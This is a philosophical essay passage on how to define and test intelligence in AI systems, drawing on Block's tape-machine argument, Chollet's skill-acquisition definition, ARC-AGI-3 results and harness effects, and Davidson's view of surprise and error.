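This answers Lovelace, but behaviour that nobody ordered can still be stupid, so it isn't in itself evidence of intelligence. The CoinRun agent, for example, ran past the coin though nobody told it to. Turing suggested that intelligent behaviour departs slightly from the strict discipline of computation, without becoming random or falling into "pointless repetitive loops". People found something similar missing in the *Sphex* wasp.

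### Intelligence without new memories

Human amnesia suggests that a model can still be intelligent when it no longer learns after training. In 1953, a surgeon treated Henry Molaison's epilepsy by removing part of the temporal lobe on both sides of his brain. Afterwards, Molaison could form hardly any new lasting memories of facts or events. He still held conversations and solved problems, and two years later he scored an above-average 112 on an intelligence test, so a good definition of intelligence should include him.

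Molaison's case is less like a frozen model than it looks. He had already been learning for 27 years, so his case isn't evidence that something could be intelligent without ever having learned. Unlike a frozen model, he could also still get better at some skills by practising. Over three days he improved at tracing a star that he could see only in a mirror, although he didn't remember having practised.

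Molaison's case shows that intelligence doesn't require the ability to form new lasting memories, but that ability can still be evidence of intelligence. In the same way, a fever is evidence of an infection even though many infected people don't have one.

### A machine with every answer on tape

Turing proposed to judge machines by a test in which an interrogator exchanges typed messages with a machine and a person and tries to tell which is which. Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen ran this test in 2025 with five-minute conversations. Judges mistook GPT-4.5, prompted to play a human character, for the person 73% of the time. They made the same mistake with ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, 23% of the time.

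Even a simple program can fool someone. The philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981), gives the example of ELIZA, which looked for key words, so that "My father is afraid of everybody" might bring the reply "What else comes to mind when you think of your father?" The secretary of ELIZA's author asked him to leave the room so that she could talk to it in private. Human judges can also be too strict and reject an intelligent machine because its style is odd. Block therefore considers defining intelligence, without relying on judges, as the capacity to reply sensibly to any series of remarks. By "intelligence" he means having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than someone else.

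Block then describes a machine that meets this definition without being intelligent. Its programmers record every possible typed conversation, up to an hour long, in which one side always replies sensibly. When the interrogator types a remark, the machine finds the recordings that begin with it, picks one at random and prints the second line. After the interrogator's next remark, it looks for recordings that begin with all three lines, and so on. The replies would always be sensible, but Block concludes that the machine "has the intelligence of a toaster", because the programmers thought of everything it says, including any clever puns.

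Block compares the tape machine with a man who plays two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other. His moves are excellent, but they aren't evidence of his own ability. So, Block argues, whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. Martians whose mental processes were quite different from ours could be intelligent, as long as those processes weren't like the tape machine's. A machine with general methods for learning and solving problems would also have intelligence of its own, not just that of its programmers.

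Block calls this view *psychologism*, and not everyone accepts his argument for it. *Behaviorism and psychologism* replies that the machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its inner processes. One weakness in that behaviour is that a machine recorded last year couldn't discuss this morning's news. Block answers that a castaway couldn't discuss it either, but could still be intelligent.

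The more common objection is that nobody could build the machine. Block supposes that there are 10¹⁵ meaningful sentences of 20 words and that an hour's conversation contains 100 of them, which makes 10¹⁵⁰⁰ possible conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He replies that a claim about what intelligence *is* fails if a counterexample is conceivable. That seems right, but the size of the tape matters a great deal when we want evidence about real machines. A language model with 70 billion weights of 16 bits each stores about 10¹² bits. It can't be looking up whole conversations, so if it replies well to enough remarks that nobody foresaw, it must be doing something more general.

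How much more general the machine must be is a separate question. Block also imagines a smaller hybrid that combines a limited number of stored conversations with tricks like ELIZA's. To rule out that kind of machine, we have to either examine the system's processing or test it on something far from anything it could have stored.

### Achieving goals

Other researchers judge intelligence by what a system can get done. John McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", defined intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world. The word "computational" excludes physical ability, so a paralysed mathematician who can do very little in the world still counts as intelligent because she can work out what to do. He thought that intelligence comes in many kinds and degrees, and he even credited thermostats with a few simple beliefs, such as that the room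 is too cold.

Sutton quoted this definition with approval in his interview with Patel, and added that a system without goals merely behaves. He didn't count next-token prediction as a goal, because predicting a text doesn't change anything in the world. Requiring goals is appealing because, without them, it is hard to see how anything could go wrong from the system's own point of view. A river that meets a dam, for example, hasn't made a mistake, because it wasn't trying to get anywhere.

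But if every goal counts, the target-seeking torpedo of the 1940s is intelligent too. McCarthy could accept this and say that it has very little intelligence. How many goals a system can achieve, and in how many circumstances, then matters more than whether it has a goal. Sutton's complaint also applies mainly to pretraining, because reinforcement learning rewards results, and an agent can change the world by, for example, booking a flight.

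A system trained by reward may act only from habit, as the CoinRun agent seems to. Skilful behaviour that leads to a result is therefore weaker evidence than behaviour that changes when the result loses its value.

### Learning new skills quickly

François Chollet's *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019) defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills over a range of tasks, taking into account its prior knowledge, its experience and how far the tasks differ from those it has met before. Skill alone is weak evidence of intelligence, because enough practice or built-in knowledge can produce it. If two people become equally good at a card game, one after three rounds and the other after thirty, the first learned more efficiently, unless she had already spent years playing similar games.

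Defining intelligence as efficient learning rules out the tape machine, which has enormous skill but can't acquire new skills. The definition is less convincing as an account of everything people mean by intelligence. An old judge, for example, may learn new software slowly and still reason superbly about a contract. The dialogue *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) sensibly treats efficient learning as a manifestation of intelligence but questions whether intelligence reduces to it.

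The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) presents a test based on Chollet's idea, made up of 135 small games, most of them private. Each is played on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. The player can press a few keys or click on a cell, but is not told the rules or the goal. The games contain no letters, numbers or familiar symbols. The designers also tried to prevent one fixed strategy from working in every game. They treated two games as too similar if one program could solve both and was less than half the combined length of separate programs for each. They aimed for random play to solve a level no more than once in 10,000 attempts.

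The score for a level is (*h*/*a*)², where *a* is the number of actions the model takes and *h* is the number a typical person who completed the level took. A model that takes twice as many actions as the person scores 25%, and one that takes ten times as many scores 1%. Later levels count for more. In a game with five levels, the weights are 1 to 5, so a model that completes only the first three, as efficiently as a person, scores (1 + 2 + 3)/15 = 40%.

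When ARC-AGI-3 was released in March 2026, the models had learned almost nothing about its games. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.50%. A model that solved only the first of five levels in each game, using twice as many actions as a human, would have scored 1.7%. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* reports a best score of 0.37% under an earlier version of the scoring, which compared models with the second-best of ten players.

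That changed within six months. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported in September that Astra scored 62.7% in one set-up and 99.9% in another. In a run of the second set-up, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. ARC Prize had expected AI systems to keep needing many more actions than people, even on games they solved.

Its notes give some idea of how it did this. In one game, Astra used a shorthand it had made up to record which grid positions operated which mechanisms, and then to write out a sequence of moves. ARC Prize let it write programs during a maze game whose rules nobody had explained. It wrote one that checked its predictions against what it then observed, which is expectation-tracking in the strong sense.

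### What the two scores measure

Both scores come from the same model. They differ because of the harness, the software that passes each picture of the game to the model and controls what else the model receives.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness |
|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |

With the standard harness, Astra has to decide what to keep in visible notes. The other harness uses OpenAI's own features, which preserve the model's private reasoning between moves and summarize a long history when it no longer fits. In July, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reported that these features raised the score of its earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. The lower score came from the official harness,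 which discarded the private reasoning after every move and eventually dropped the oldest moves as well.

The bottom row of the table suggests that the handling of old moves accounts for a large part of the difference. With reasoning switched off, there is presumably no private reasoning to preserve, yet scores in the two harnesses still differ by more than 60 points. In *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, TNW similarly points out that Astra without reasoning in OpenAI's set-up beats Astra with maximum reasoning in the standard one by 34 points. TNW also corrects its own earlier comparison of Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. Sol's score came from the standard harness, where Astra scored 62.7%, which is still an enormous improvement.

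Astra's weights stay the same during a game, so whatever it learns about the rules has to be in its context, and a harness that discards part of the context can discard some of that learning. The standard harness puts the model in a position a little like Molaison's, except that the model can leave itself notes. The higher score is the fairer comparison with people, because the human testers kept their memories and a person who forgot her reasoning after every move would do badly too. The lower score is also useful because it measures how well the model manages when it must decide for itself what will be worth remembering. Using the standard harness also lets ARC Prize compare models from different companies under the same conditions.

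Neither harness told Astra how to play. In earlier tests, researchers had built harnesses around a few of the public games. With one such harness, Claude Opus 4.6's score rose from 0% to 97.1% on a variant of one game but stayed at 0% on another. The 97.1% score mostly reflected the ingenuity of the people who built the harness, much as the tape machine reflects the intelligence of its programmers. Memory features that work for any long task don't raise this problem.

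ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress but doesn't call it artificial general intelligence (AGI), which it defines as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. The games test a small sample of such skills, and they have fixed rules and definite endings, unlike most of life. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games with the standard harness. It had warned at the release that a perfect score would not prove AGI.

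Chollet's own definition gives further reasons for caution. It takes account of prior experience, and outsiders don't know how much Astra practised on similar games during training. ARC Prize suspected that such practice had inflated scores on the earlier versions of its test. A Gemini model solving one of those puzzles used the test's numbering of the colours, which the prompt hadn't mentioned. The new score also counts only actions, not the amount of thinking. The 99.9% run cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 a game, while the human testers earned about $13 for each game they attempted, before a small bonus.

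ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games, but it accepted a game if at least two of ten people finished it. OpenAI estimates that the average tester would have scored 48% on the public games. The original instructions told models that their goal was to win, but models had to discover what counted as winning. A high score is therefore good evidence that a model can work out an unfamiliar goal, but not that it has goals of its own.

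### The idea of having been wrong

Other philosophers would not accept success at any number of games as sufficient evidence of intelligence. Donald Davidson argued in *Rational Animals* (1982) that a creature can't have beliefs without being open to surprise, and that surprise requires more than reacting to something unexpected. Suppose I believe there is a coin in my pocket, turn the pocket out and find nothing. To be surprised in Davidson's sense, I have to notice that my belief was false. That is a belief about a belief, and it requires the idea that things can be one way while I take them to be another. He thought that only creatures with language have this idea.

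Self-monitoring in the weak sense is not enough for intelligence, and it is poor evidence of it. In 2009, ice blocked the speed sensors of an Air France airliner over the Atlantic. When the speed readings disagreed, the autopilot switched itself off and left the flying to the crew. It had checked its inputs, found a conflict and stopped relying on them, but hardly anyone would call it intelligent for that. Engineers had foreseen such a conflict and decided in advance what should happen.

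Turing distinguished two kinds of mistake. In an error of functioning, a fault makes a machine behave differently from its design. In an error of conclusion, the machine works as designed but produces something false. The autopilot can detect errors of the first kind, such as a failed sensor, but not the second. A language model that writes that 12 × 8 is 95 has made an error of conclusion. It has no broken part, so it can find the mistake only by comparing what it wrote with what is true.

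John Haugeland and Brian Cantwell Smith build their accounts on this relation to the truth. Haugeland, who complained that computers don't give a damn, used chess to explain what he thought they lacked. In his example, a player sees that her bishop, which can stand only on white squares, is on a black one. She won't accept what the rules make impossible, so instead of just recording the new position, she looks again, suspects that somebody knocked the piece, or asks whether they are still playing chess. In *The Promise of Artificial Intelligence* (2019), Cantwell Smith calls the processing of symbols "reckoning" and reserves "judgment" for a system that holds its symbols answerable to the world they describe.

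These standards seem too demanding as requirements for intelligence. A crow that bends a wire to reach food is acting intelligently whether or not it has the concept of a false belief. Davidson was writing about belief and thought, so he could perhaps allow the crow some cleverness without thought, but then his condition isn't a condition for intelligence in the ordinary sense. Haugeland's standard doesn't easily account for clever people who are careless about the truth, such as a barrister who gives a brilliant closing speech without caring whether her client is innocent.

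The same behaviour would still be strong evidence of intelligence, though. The agents in Kraishan's experiment fell well short of the chess player, because they often accepted wrong values that looked normal. Llama's uncertainty rises after an unlikely word, but this also falls short of Davidson's surprise, because it can happen without Llama representing an earlier belief as false. Claude comes closer when it disowns a word that researchers had put into its answer, though a simple comparison with an earlier internal state could produce that too.

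### The dispute in 2026

These disagreements underlie much of the current argument over whether general intelligence has already arrived. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) conclude that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are already generally intelligent (quoted in Daily Nous, *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). Johnson, writing for their university, says that *Nature* invited the comment and that it followed a year of discussion among the four of them, who work in philosophy, linguistics, and computer and data science.

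Chen and colleagues assume that people have general intelligence. A fair standard therefore can't demand perfection or mastery of every subject, because people would fail it. They also object to sceptics who respond to each success by predicting a failure a little further on. This objection is fair against anyone who treated low scores as proof that models can't think and then dismissed high ones. It is weaker against ARC Prize, because Chollet said in spring 2026 that rapid gains on the new games would be real progress towards AGI, according to Semafor's *AI research foundation releases test that will warn when AGI arrives*, and ARC Prize said much the same when the gains came.

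*Why comparisons between AI and human intelligence miss the point* (Rodriguez Louro and Rodger, 2026) argues that human intelligence is social, embodied and collective, so comparing a model with a single person misses most of it. Science and law are collective in this way, since no individual could have produced them. But a person alone on an island is still intelligent, and language models also draw on collective work because they learned from the writing of millions of people. The blog post *Turing cycles* (2026) suggests that models may be intelligent in one sense and not in another.

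Another objection is that Chen and colleagues judge people and language models by their behaviour, as if both were black boxes. Our idea of intelligence comes from people, while engineers built language models and know that training made them good at predicting tokens. Block's argument gives this objection some support, since behaviour can mislead when we know how a machine produces it. However, knowing what a training procedure rewards is different from knowing what the trained network does. Nobody designed the feature in Llama that tracks errors in the value of its moves, and researchers had to search for it. We still know too little about how language models work to decide on that basis whether they are intelligent, as we can for the tape machine.

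The two sides are also divided over memory. In *A Definition of AGI*, Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) split the abilities of a well-educated adult into ten areas worth 10% each. GPT-5 reached 57% overall but scored zero for storing long-term memories. They warn that a long context can hide this gap without closing it. Molaison might have lost most of the same ten points, and he was plainly intelligent. The score is therefore a better measure of how much of the human range a system covers than of whether it is intelligent. Someone can agree with Chen and colleagues that current models are intelligent and with Hendrycks and colleagues that they lack an ability almost every adult has. That lack matters more when a system has to do a job for a year than when it has to answer a question.

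### Results that a fixed rule could not easily produce

Tests of the four capacities can avoid some of this dispute by looking for results that are hard to get without the capacity being tested. No result is conclusive, because Block's programmers could in principle have put any behaviour on tape. Every learning system also follows fixed rules at some level, as Turing pointed out. But a good test can rule out a rule written or learned for that particular behaviour, like the one that disconnects the autopilot. It uses situations that nobody prepared the system for, and includes cases where the simple rule and the real capacity would lead to different behaviour.

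| Capacity | Behaviour that a fixed rule could produce | Result that it could not easily produce |
|---|---|---|
| Error correction | Writing "wait" and answering again after every answer | Finding an unfamiliar kind of fault in its own work without a prompt, repairing it, and leaving right answers alone |
| Expectation-tracking | Raising an alarm whenever a reading leaves a set range | Predicting the effect of its own action in an unfamiliar world, and changing every later plan that relied on the failed prediction |
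| Self-monitoring | Expressing doubt about questions that most people find hard | Declining the questions that it would get wrong, on new topics, when an equally able system would get different ones wrong |
| Preference | Always choosing the first option, or always returning to one set point | Giving up a favourite option as soon as it learns that the outcome is worthless, before trying it again, and making the same trade-offs in new wording |
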